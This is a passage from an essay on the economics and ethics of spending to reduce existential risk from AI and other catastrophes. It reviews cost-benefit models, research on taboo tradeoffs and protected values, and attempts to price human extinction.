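3. Together they would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. That reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years.

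The benefits are therefore about 1.6 times the costs. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious numbers throughout. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, and with a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Those years alone would be worth $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

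Most of the programme can be justified without estimating extinction risk. Its itemized costs come to about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion is for biological threats. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic programmes would cost. This calculation is much better supported than any estimate of the danger from AI.

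It does not show whether the AI research is worthwhile, though, because a list can pass the test even if one item on it is useless. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. At their cautious values, that money would pay for itself if it had a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe during the decade. Many people would find that easy to believe, but it is still a judgement, because nobody has measured the research's effects.

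### How much safety does a dollar buy?

The weakest premise in both arguments is that spending reduces risk by a known amount. In Jones's main case, the United States would have to spend about $9 trillion to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect at least the same reduction for $400 billion. They cover more hazards, and cheap measures against pandemics may explain part of the gap. But the estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty, which is enough to reverse the answer, because at Jones's cost Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost far more than it is worth.

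Neither figure comes from data. Jones tries a range of values to see how the result changes. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and judge that their programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This thought experiment makes the claim easier to grasp but provides no evidence for it.

Jones also gives a rough calculation that assumes spending 1% more on safety lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. His formula then gives a budget of 1.8% of GDP. With the units corrected, this is 0.18% a year for ten years, or about $56 billion a year in the United States. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. The rough calculation supports much more spending than that because it assumes that the first few billion dollars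 are extremely effective, whereas in the main model they achieve almost nothing. Whether society spends too little on AI safety depends on which assumption is closer to the truth, and the calculation can't show this because it takes the assumption as given.

Asteroid defence is a useful contrast because engineers can test it. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier guesses that such work has halved the risk of a devastating impact, at a cost of about $3 billion. That would save roughly 4,000 American lives on average over ten years, so the United States has paid about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the value Jones uses. In a 2023 survey, 60% of American adults said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA. Chevalier suggests that people may mind extinction less than the sum of the individual deaths, or may find tiny probabilities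 hard to judge. Governments have spent far less than the method implies they should, even where the technology works.

AI safety spending could also raise the total risk if better safety methods lead companies to release more powerful systems sooner. Neither model includes this effect, although something similar happens with the log-utility planner in Jones's model of the gamble.

Deciding what counts as spending on safety is also difficult. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most proposals for reducing the danger also affect how AI develops. A rule requiring long tests before release might cost little money but delay new medicines by years. Jones's model leaves out such delays, because income in it grows at the same rate however much people spend on safety.

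### Why not appeal to future generations?

Many longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter most, argue for preventing extinction because extinction would stop an enormous number of future people from living good lives. Shulman and Thornley avoid this argument in public policy because, if the loss of those lives outweighs everything else, governments should impose extreme burdens on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. Governments might have to pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or keep colonies of people permanently isolated so that someone could rebuild after a disaster. To pay for this, they would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would remove them from office.

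They also think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of the same reduction in risk, because the cheapest measures come first and later ones add less. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. If safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second, whichever measure is adopted first removes half a percentage point of risk, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

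Refuges that could help survivors rebuild are an exception. They do badly in an ordinary analysis because they would save few people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund them according to what citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each a year, refuges would receive $1.65 billion a year.

The objection to longtermism applies only if future generations get overwhelming weight. A government could give them some weight without accepting unlimited sacrifice, as in Jones's case with a single future generation. Leaving future people out makes the argument acceptable to more voters, but it can also change the best budget. In the corrected version of Jones's model, counting that one generation raises the best budget from zero to about 5% of GDP.

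### Paying almost everything, or not building AI

Growiec and Prettner calculate the largest share of consumption that people would give up every year, forever, to make a dangerous AI completely safe. With log utility, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They would give up about 25% to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later.

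These shares are so high partly because AI would make people much richer. Giving up 87.5% would cut consumption to an eighth of today's level, but at 30% growth it would recover in about seven years.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", but their numbers alone don't establish this. They calculate the most we should pay to remove the risk completely, and do not model how much risk any real spending would remove. An expensive measure that hardly reduces the risk might not be worth funding, even if removing the risk completely would be worth nearly everything we have.

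If nobody can make the AI safe enough, their planner may refuse to build it. With γ = 2, a 3 in 100,000 chance of immediate extinction is enough for the planner to refuse at every growth rate and discount rate they tried. With γ = 1.5, the planner also refuses if the yearly risk rises without limit as people get richer. A very patient planner with γ = 0.7 refuses any AI that is certain to cause extinction eventually. For this planner, the future has infinite value even with ordinary growth, so no finite period of abundance can compensate for losing it.

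The refusals at γ = 2 depend on the high value of life in Growiec and Prettner's model. In that case, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With Jones's value and the same γ, a planner would accept a risk of several per cent for 10% growth. These refusals are therefore weak evidence that people would refuse AI over a risk of 3 in 100,000.

### Does knowing about the risk weaken the case for prevention?

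The impatience that Growiec and Prettner describe in "The Paradox of Doom" could reduce these budgets. Learning of a higher risk of extinction makes people at least as impatient as learning of an equal increase in their own risk of death. People who care about their descendants can normally take comfort that their children will outlive them, but not if extinction would kill their children too.

Including the risk in the discount rate has a small effect over a decade. The risk of 1.85% per decade in Shulman and Thornley's argument adds about 0.19 percentage points to the yearly rate, which would lower the value of their programme from $646 billion to about $634 billion. The effect is much larger for projects that pay off over centuries.

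A higher risk can also strengthen the case for prevention. When Jones doubles the starting risk, his recommended budget rises from 15.8% to 23.2%, because the same spending now removes twice as much risk. Recommended spending would also rise with the risk in the corrected model. The paradox comes from danger that the spending cannot reduce. Someone who expects a nuclear war to kill everyone within a few decades has less reason to pay for AI safety, but more reason to pay to prevent the war.

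Growiec and Prettner offer the paradox as one reason governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes. They also say that politicians mostly act as if the risk of extinction were zero. If so, the impatience that comes from acknowledging the risk can't explain much of the neglect so far, though it could make the neglect harder to correct.

### Paying to reduce a risk and accepting one for gain

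Lashkari shows that one equation covers both of Jones's papers. In it, someone chooses an action that changes the probability of extinction and how well off people are if they survive. The action is running AI for longer in the first paper and spending money on safety in the second. This might seem to imply that anyone who accepts the method for safety budgets must also accept it for gambles.

Even in the model, what a person would pay to remove a large risk differs greatly from what they would want in return for accepting it. With the utility function from the first paper, γ = 2, and a year of life worth six years' consumption, a person would give up 5.7% of consumption for life to remove a 1% risk of death, and would want 6.5% more consumption to accept it. At 10%, the person would give up 37.5% to remove the risk but would want three times as much consumption to accept it. Above one in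 seven, no amount of consumption would be enough for the person to accept the risk, but they would still give up only a limited share to remove it. The price people would pay for safety therefore cannot serve as the price at which someone may expose them to a large danger.

If a safety programme passes the test when the model ignores future generations and everything people value about humanity beyond their own survival, adding those values would usually strengthen the case for it. If a gamble passes the same test, adding them could reverse the result. Shulman and Thornley can therefore leave the distant future out of their calculation and still make a sound case for spending, but a company could not leave it out to show that its gamble is acceptable.

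Creating a danger is also morally different from failing to remove one. A town might reasonably decline to spend $50 million on a crash barrier that would save one life on average. That doesn't mean a factory owner may release a chemical that will kill one resident on average because the factory earns $50 million. The town has other uses for its money, and it did not create the danger for profit. Likewise, the corrected version of Jones's model may imply that a 1% risk from AI is too expensive to reduce, but that would not make it acceptable for a company to create the risk, since the company could avoid it by not building the system.

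A strict consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, would reject this distinction and say that a death counts the same however it comes about. The distinction is also harder to apply when preventing extinction means delaying AI. If AI would have cured fatal diseases, some patients will die because of the delay, and they may not have agreed to it.

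## Why do people recoil from the tradeoff?

Many people object to weighing human extinction against income before they see any numbers. Psychologists have studied similar reactions mostly in hospitals, markets and courtrooms, where only a few lives are at stake. But a few surveys about extinction itself have found that the public does not reliably put humanity's survival first when it has to choose.

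### Outrage at thinking about it

A taboo tradeoff is an exchange of something people hold sacred, such as life, for something ordinary, such as money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked students from campus political groups to judge five routine purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, including votes, transplant organs and the right to adopt an orphan. They measured moral outrage on a seven-point scale that combined anger, harsh judgements of anyone who would allow the exchange, and a wish to shun such people. Outrage averaged 2.7 for the routine purchases and 4.5 for the taboo ones, though libertarians barely reacted to either.

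The students also said how willing they were to campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalize the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives who had just read the list of taboo exchanges scored about 5.6 out of 7, and those who had not yet read it scored about 4.4. Tetlock and colleagues think that merely considering the exchanges left people feeling tainted and eager to make up for it, though they concede that the list may instead have made the threat seem more real.

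In their second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that will save five-year-old Johnny, or use the money for better equipment and for salaries to attract talented doctors. In another version he has one liver, and must choose between Johnny and a six-year-old who is just as ill. Robert decides either quickly or after long thought. These are the average outrage scores, out of 7:

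| Robert's choice | Decides quickly | Decides after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or money: he saves Johnny | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Johnny or money: he keeps the money | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Johnny or another boy: he saves either one | 4.4 | 3.2 |

Taking a long time to decide made Robert look worse when he was choosing between Johnny and money, even if he saved Johnny, but it made him look better when he was choosing between Johnny and another child.

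The two versions differ less than they seem. Better equipment and doctors also save patients, so Robert may be weighing Johnny against other people in both versions, but in the money version nobody can say who they are. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo tradeoff once someone redescribes it as routine or as a tragic choice between two sacred things. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, argues similarly that in war, a person can stop feeling bound by a taboo against a weapon when it conflicts with another norm.

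Jones's best-known result, a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for 55 times the income, is a very clear example of a taboo tradeoff because it exchanges lives for money. Bostrom's surgery patient and the version of Jones's model in which AI halves the death rate both involve risking lives to save lives. If people react to extinction as they did to Johnny's transplant, they should find these two tradeoffs easier to accept, even though the risks are about as large or larger. This is a guess, since Tetlock and colleagues tested nothing on that scale.

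### Do people mean it when they say "never"?

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, use the term "protected values" for values that people resist trading, especially for money. They propose that these values come from rules about what a person may do, and only partly from beliefs about which outcomes are worst. For instance, people with a protected value for forests say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would change nothing. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that the tendency to object more to causing a loss than to allowing the same loss is especially strong in people with protected values.

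Taken literally, a protected value has infinite weight, so no benefit could justify even a tiny chance of violating it. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested whether people hold their values this strictly. They asked 49 people to act as a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible benefits included halving child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries, and the possible harms included killing one in every million people who ate the wheat. In cases where participants said they would not accept any harm of the kind described, they still approved the wheat 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. When the chance of harm was one in ten, they approved it less than 8% of the time.

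Baron and Leshner's description of protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held" seems too dismissive. In another of their experiments, students judged 57% of the actions on a list to be unacceptable whatever the benefit. When an interviewer then asked them to think of a benefit that would make these actions acceptable, they changed their answers for only about a tenth of them.

The wheat results undermine the claim that life and money can never be compared, since people accept some risk to life for a large enough benefit. They give less support to extrapolating from tiny risks to larger ones, as Jones does with wage data, because someone who approves a one-in-ten-million chance of harm has not agreed to a one-in-three chance. Baron and Leshner suggest measuring how people trade off tiny risks and extrapolating from there, but leave open whether people would accept the extrapolation.

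### Juries that punish the calculation

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a hypothetical case about a car accident. The versions differed in whether and how the carmaker had compared the cost of a safety improvement with its benefits. The mock jurors awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company rather than compensate victims, more often if the company had done the analysis. Doing a sound analysis of the kind government agencies use did not protect the company.

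Jurors also imposed larger penalties if the company had put a higher value on life. This is perverse, because a company that values life more highly will pay for more safety. Viscusi attributes this to jurors using the company's figure as an anchor, a starting point for their own award.

Real juries have reacted similarly. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had analysed the costs of fire injuries and design changes. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a minivan's rear door opened in a crash and six-year-old Sergio Jimenez was thrown out and killed. A stronger latch would have cost $100,000 for new tooling and 50 cents per vehicle. Viscusi suspects that jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with one dead child and ignore how unlikely the accident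 was.

The jurors' anger in that case does not necessarily conflict with the economics. At $10 million per statistical life, a 50-cent part is worth fitting if it prevents more than one death per 20 million vehicles, ignoring tooling costs. Chrysler maintained that the latch posed no significant risk, but its decision would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test only if the risk were extremely small. A written analysis also proves that a company knew about a danger, and jurors may reasonably blame it more for that. Neither point explains why a higher value of life should increase the penalty, so at least that part of the reaction looks like a mistake.

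In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun finds Viscusi's result unsurprising, given the outcry when people learned that Ford had used a cost-benefit analysis to reject an $11 safety change to its Pinto. This reaction may also make products more dangerous. Viscusi thinks General Motors, which later had to recall cars with faulty ignition switches, may have done little systematic analysis of such risks because earlier juries had punished carmakers for doing so.

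### Is extinction worse than losing almost everyone?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. They adapted a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit to test whether people consider extinction *uniquely* bad. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead.

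People who count deaths will choose the step from nobody dying to 80% dying, since it involves four times as many deaths as the step from 80% to 100%. Those who care most about humanity's future will choose the second step, because the surviving 20% could otherwise rebuild. The table shows the share who chose the second step. The samples of 1,251 British and 855 American adults were divided among five versions of the question.

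| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe sterilizes people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity, if it survives, reaches a future better in every way | 77% | 67% |

Oxford students answered much like the British public. In the basic version, 37% chose the step to 100%, and in the last version 77% did. Among people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 24 of 28 chose that step in the basic version.

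Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The reminder's effect supports this, but neglect can't be the whole explanation. After reading that extinction would leave humanity with no future, half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still thought the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference. Some of them may care more about people who are already alive, as Bostrom's planner does. The 77% is also weak evidence of how people would judge the loss of the real future, because that version guarantees a world without war, crime or sadness. In the earlier American survey, people expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

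People may also recoil because they are reluctant to respond in proportion to large numbers. *Value Analysis of Political Behavior* (Baron, 2003) summarizes experiments by David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues in which people valued saving a fixed number of lives less when those lives belonged to a larger population at risk. The researchers called this psychophysical numbing. Numbing could make the last fifth of humanity seem to matter less than the first four-fifths. But the percentages were the same in every version of Schubert's question, so numbing alone cannot explain why the answers changed so much.

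### How high a priority?

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report five studies from 2022 to 2024 in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. When they asked 185 Americans about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median participant thought the world should spend 11% of its income on this. For comparison, Shulman and Thornley's whole programme would cost about 0.13% of US GDP a year.

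Another group of 251 Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction prevention came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. The 11% is therefore a poor guide to what people would give up. In *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, Baron and Greene (1996) reported 11 experiments on why people state similar values for very different amounts of a good, and concluded that people respond mainly to how important that type of good seems.

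People rank extinction low even though they think it is possible. The median American in Coleman's studies put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median among 143 Chinese participants was 15%. When the researchers asked how likely extinction would have to be to become the top priority, the median answers were 30% among Americans and 40% among Chinese participants. In the first American group, 71% gave a threshold above their own estimate of the risk. Since 63% of the same group had said extinction should already be the top priority, at least a third of them contradicted themselves.

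Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They asked 1,000 participants how likely extinction would have to be to become the top priority, but first asked half of them the same question about a disaster that killed everyone in a city of a million. Answering the city question first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but people still ranked extinction no higher against healthcare, education and other current issues. In the last study, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of an event by its consequences. This did not change their priorities either, though it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%.

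These priorities seem inconsistent with the idea that people hold humanity's survival sacred in the way they do Johnny's life. One possible explanation is that the survey was about how much effort to put into preventing harms, while protected values are mostly rules against causing them. Someone could, without contradiction, rank extinction below homelessness and still be appalled by a company that risked extinction for profit.

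### The case for calling it a bias

Baron gives the best argument for distrusting the recoil. He thinks that people learn simple moral rules because the rules usually lead to good results, then keep applying them in unusual cases where they do harm. In one experiment he describes, people imagined that a flu epidemic would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Most would refuse the vaccine even if it were much less deadly than the flu. The highest vaccine risk these participants would accept averaged about 5 deaths in 10,000, so they would let a child face about twice the risk of death to avoid causing the death themselves. Their reluctance weakens when people imagine being the child, who has no reason to care where the danger comes from.

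On this reading, people who refuse to weigh extinction against anything else make the same mistake. Humanity already runs some risk from nuclear weapons and pandemics, and any budget for reducing that risk implies that some further reduction was not worth the money. Refusing to work out the tradeoff doesn't remove it and makes it harder to criticize. The reaction can also depend on things that should not matter. Describing a choice differently can reduce the outrage without saving anyone, and Viscusi's jurors imposed larger penalties on companies that placed a higher value on life. Baron argues that judgements that change with the description should not count as people's most considered view.

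Baron openly assumes utilitarianism, the theory that we should choose whatever produces the best consequences overall, and he calls departures from it biases, so this argument is not fully neutral. Someone who thinks that causing a death is worse than allowing one will not accept that the vaccine result shows a bias. The jurors' anchoring is a better example, because almost any moral theory would count it as an error.

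### The case for calling it evidence

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973) that a decent person finds some acts unthinkable. Such a person does not weigh these acts, because even treating them as options would be shameful. Williams complained that a utilitarian will have something to say even about the difference between massacring seven million people and massacring seven million and one.

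Tetlock and colleagues give a similar example from ordinary life, in which a parent who works out what a child is worth in money has already failed as a parent, whatever the figure. Fiske and Tetlock add in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find such questions offensive in themselves, as well as difficult. The same objection in the case of extinction would be that anyone who asks how much growth would justify risking everyone's lives has already assumed a right to risk them. Jones's model has no term for that right, so a different value for γ, or for a year of life, would change the planner's answer but could not express the objection. People may find the objection compelling without being able to say what the model leaves out.

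Some evidence fits this reading. Coleman and colleagues found that the loss of all human progress and the failure of a duty to protect future generations were among the reasons people endorsed most strongly for why extinction would be bad. Jones's main spending estimate and Bostrom's life-year models include neither. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that people with strong protected values about the environment gave the same answers however the outcomes were worded, while people with few such values were easily swayed by the wording. They also found that these values were associated more often with a felt duty to act than with a ban on acting, which contradicts Ritov and Baron. If strong moral commitments make people harder to manipulate, Baron's main reason for discounting those commitments is much weaker.

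The feeling is still an unreliable guide. Tetlock's students treated paying someone to do one's compulsory military service as taboo, but during the American Civil War the law allowed drafted men to hire a substitute. Libertarians hardly felt the outrage. Williams was also writing about what a person does, so his argument is much stronger against gambling with extinction than against budgeting to prevent it. A finance minister who finds the subject unthinkable will still set a budget for prevention, probably a small one. People who feel outrage overlook the difference between gambling and prevention, as they did when Robert thought for too long before saving Johnny.

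### What would tell the two apart?

An experiment could describe an AI project with a fixed chance of causing extinction and fixed benefits, and vary the other details. Some details would matter morally on almost any view, such as whether the people at risk had voted on the project or would share the gains. Others would be superficial, such as whether the developer had written its calculation down, or whether the benefits were described as higher incomes or as the hospitals those incomes would pay for. If people's outrage depended mainly on the vote and the sharing of gains, they would be responding to something that the models omit. If it depended mainly on the presentation, Baron's diagnosis would look right. The existing studies of hospitals and juries are much more informative about presentation than about consent.

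Showing that people keep their view under pressure would not establish whether it is a stubborn bias or a considered commitment, because both survive a 15-minute lesson in expected value. Asking people to compare options side by side has a different problem, because it is disputable whether the comparison improves their judgement. Bartels (2008) found that moral rules influenced people's approval of a harmful choice when they judged it alone, but that total harm mattered more when they saw both choices together. A defender of cost-benefit analysis will trust the side-by-side judgement as better informed, while Williams could reply that a decent person refuses to compare the options.

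Baron's request to imagine being the child suggests a better test, because with extinction everyone is in the child's position. The test is whether people would still object to a project if they understood that it would probably lengthen their own lives and accepted the estimates behind that claim. If most of them stopped objecting, their original objection would resemble the reluctance to vaccinate. If they still objected, the count of life-years would be leaving out something they care about more than their own survival.

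## Can the loss of everyone be given a price?

Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). He wanted governments to take unlikely disasters more seriously and thought cost-benefit analysis would help even if it relied on guesses.

### Posner's $600 trillion

As Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Posner took 6 billion deaths, doubled them to include future people who would never live, and valued each life at $50,000, about a hundredth of the usual American figure. Posner used this lower value for any risk of death below one in a million, arguing that wage studies do not cover such small risks and that people tend to ignore them.

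Posner used the result to assess the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator on Long Island that began operating in 2000. Physicists had discussed a remote possibility that its collisions would create a "strangelet", a particle that could convert the whole Earth into a dense sphere about 100 metres across. Posner put the collider's benefits at $250 million a year, which he called a "wild guess". Over ten years, discounted at 3%, the benefits come to $2.1 billion, against $1.7 billion to build and run the machine, leaving a gain of about $400 million. But a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of losing $600 trillion is an expected loss of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the ten years at the same discount rate. The collider therefore fails the cost-benefit test by about $100 million.

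Parson shows that other inputs easily reverse this result. One team of physicists put the yearly probability at no more than 1 in 500 million, which would reduce the expected loss to $10 million. A conventional value of life would make extinction 40 to 100 times as costly.

Posner's prices also rank disasters in the wrong order. In his book, an asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people costs $3 quadrillion, five times as much as one that kills everyone. The smaller asteroid is more likely to strike, so he values each of its victims at $2 million instead of $50,000. In a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he prices a biological attack that kills 100 million Americans at $700 trillion, which is also more than the price of extinction. The hundredfold cut in the value of each life causes this error. People already pay less to remove a smaller risk, so lowering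 the value of each life as well counts the improbability twice. At $2 million per life, Posner's method would price extinction at $24 quadrillion, more than either of the smaller disasters.

### An average of lives and wealth

Posner's figure is still in use. In a report for the AI safety group Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared scenarios in which people lose control of AI. They found 12 in the literature that were detailed enough for them to estimate a monetary cost, and four of these ended in extinction. For those four they used $543.5 trillion, the average of Posner's $600 trillion and the world's total wealth of $487 trillion. They included total wealth because they reasoned that extinction would destroy the value of all of it.

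Averaging these two estimates makes little sense because they measure different things. One is a heavily reduced value of human lives, and the other is what living people would pay each other for the world's houses, land and shares. They are close only because Posner chose $50,000 per life. At $2 million, the average would have been about $12 quadrillion. If we ignore inflation, the choice between the two estimates would also decide whether Posner's collider passes a cost-benefit test. It breaks even when extinction costs about $500 trillion, so it fails at $600 trillion and narrowly passes at $487 trillion.

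The weakness matters less in the report itself, because Stix and colleagues use the figure only to place scenarios on a logarithmic scale. Extinction scores about 100, and a price a hundred times higher would raise that to about 114. But a pandemic the size of Covid-19 scores 89 by the same formula, so the gaps between scores don't show how much worse one disaster is than another.

### Why small risks are a poor guide to large ones

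Using the full value of a statistical life creates a different problem, because the total is more than anyone could pay. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, or about 700 years of the world's present output.

Posner notes that most of the studies behind this exchange rate between money and risk cover yearly risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Jones's figure for removing a 1% risk is $100,000, which many Americans could pay over several years. For a 33% risk, the same multiplication gives $3.3 million, which cannot be what most people would give to remove the risk, because it is more than they could ever pay.

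Parson writes that consistent models of utility give a nearly constant value per life only up to a risk of about 1 in 1,000. The utility function from Jones's first model fits this, with γ = 2 and a year of life worth six years' consumption. If we multiply the risk by a constant value per life, a person would give up 0.6% of consumption for life to avoid a risk of 1 in 1,000, which almost exactly matches the function. At a risk of 10%, multiplying gives 60%, but the function gives 37.5%. At 33%, the figures are 200% and 67%.

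The sum a person would demand to *accept* a risk errs in the opposite direction. The Harvard Crimson cites Posner's remark that most of us might want many billions of dollars to play one round of Russian roulette. Multiplying $10 million by the one-in-six chance of death gives only $1.7 million. With the utility function above, no sum would be enough.

This objection invalidates any price for extinction that comes from multiplying the value of a statistical life by the world's population. It affects Jones's estimates much less. His figure for removing a 1% risk is only about 6% too high by this standard, and his model of the gamble accounts for larger risks through the utility function. But we cannot use wages for slightly dangerous jobs to confirm the shape of that function at a risk of one in three.

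Wage studies also leave out the value people place on the lives of others. In their book *Priceless*, which Sunstein (2005) reviews in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling complain that the studies measure only what people would pay to protect themselves. Many would pay far more to protect a child. A worker who dies in an accident usually leaves a family who can live on the savings or the insurance. Human extinction would kill the family too, so danger pay could not support them.

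### Compensation when nobody is left

Cost-benefit analysis is usually justified on the grounds that a policy's winners could compensate its losers. As Broome argued in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978), this justification fails if the policy kills anybody.

Under the compensation test, the cost of a loss is the smallest sum that would fully make up for it. Money is no use to the dead, so if we set aside what they might leave to others, no finite sum makes up for a death. Every project that kills someone then has an infinite cost, including one that spares millions of people great suffering. In 1969 the economist E. J. Mishan tried to avoid this result by pricing the risk of death before anyone knows who will die, since people accept finite sums for small risks. Economists still price risk this way.

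Broome thinks Mishan's method takes unfair advantage of ignorance. Suppose a computer has printed the names of the people a project will kill and sealed them in a box. If officials open the box, the cost is infinite, but if they leave it shut, the project may pass. Or suppose a government must choose between a project that will kill one known person and one that will kill a thousand unknown people. The method favours killing the thousand. If people ignore any risk below one in ten million, a country of 50 million can kill five people at random and record no cost.

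Broome concludes that we should judge such projects ex post, by how things turn out, rather than ex ante, by people's prospects before the risk resolves. He does not conclude that life is infinitely valuable or that every deadly project is wrong. No number of roses could compensate someone for a serious injury either, but that shows only that roses are a bad measure of such injuries. On his view, a compensation test can sometimes show that a project is good, but never that a deadly project is bad.

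Mishan's defence was that each person is the best judge of their own interests, so the right cost to record is whatever payment they accept, aware of how little they know. Broome answers that the government knows someone will die and that no payment would satisfy that person, and that this knowledge ought to override what people accept. But the people exposed to the risk usually know this too. Drivers know that some of them will die this year, and most would still prefer a road policy that weighs small risks against time and money to one that treats every death as an infinite cost.

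The charge of exploiting ignorance is weaker for extinction. In Broome's examples, the government knows that someone will die but not who. Extinction would kill everyone, so the uncertainty is about whether it will happen, and no group gains from another group's bad luck.

After an industrial accident, the owner can at least compensate the victim's family. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, so any payment would have to be made in advance, for bearing the risk. At $10 million per statistical life, a company that exposed 340 million Americans to a 1% risk of death would owe them $34 trillion, more than a year's US GDP. If the company pays nothing, the claim that it could have paid does little to justify the risk. Broome wrote in 1978 that most people already accepted that the test is valid only when compensation is actually paid.

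In *How to value a person's life*, he later advises against treating compensation as a measure of value. Some projects that cause deaths are worthwhile, so a measure by which they all fail must be a bad one. Economists turned to the value of a statistical life instead, which he blames on a strong ideology behind traditional cost-benefit analysis.

### Several catastrophes at once

A sound price for preventing one catastrophe depends on what we are already paying to prevent others. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis assumes that each project is small compared with the whole economy, so that funding one hardly changes whether the next is worthwhile. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this assumption fails for very large projects. In their main model, where disasters destroy part of the world's consumption, preventing each disaster on its own can be worth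 the cost even though preventing all of them is not.

The same thing can happen with extinction. Suppose AI and an engineered virus each have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and only one of them can strike, so the total risk is 20%. Removing either danger would permanently cost 30% of today's consumption. The utility function is the same as before.

| Dangers removed | Chance of survival | Utility if humanity survives | Expected utility |
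|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| One | 90% | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Both | 100% | 4.5 | 4.5 |

An analyst who studied either the AI programme or the virus programme alone would approve it, but if the government adopted both, people would be worse off than if it had done nothing. Each programme removes the same amount of risk, but the second takes its 30% of consumption from people who have already given up 30% and miss the money much more. They would pay up to 40% of their consumption to remove either danger alone, but only about 55% to remove both.

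Studies of single dangers can therefore produce budgets that nobody could pay all at once, such as 28% of GDP to avoid one pandemic and 87.5% of consumption to make AI safe. This is much less of a problem for modest budgets. The programme that Shulman and Thornley propose is too small to make people noticeably poorer, so funding one part barely affects the case for the rest.

### Can any price be right?

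Some critics think that no price for human life could be correct, however carefully economists worked it out. They hold that life and money are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures the value of both. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, the political scientist Steven Kelman, and Ackerman and Heinzerling have all defended versions of this view. Combined, their argument runs as follows:

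1. Cost-benefit analysts measure the value of a life by what people pay, or accept, for changes in their risk of death.
2. Payments measure a thing's value only if it is the kind of thing that people properly value by trading it.
3. People properly value human lives in other ways, such as through love and respect, and these create duties that are not for sale.
4. So the payments do not measure the value of lives, and a higher figure would be no more correct than a lower one.
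5. A decision about lives that rests on such a figure is therefore unjustified.

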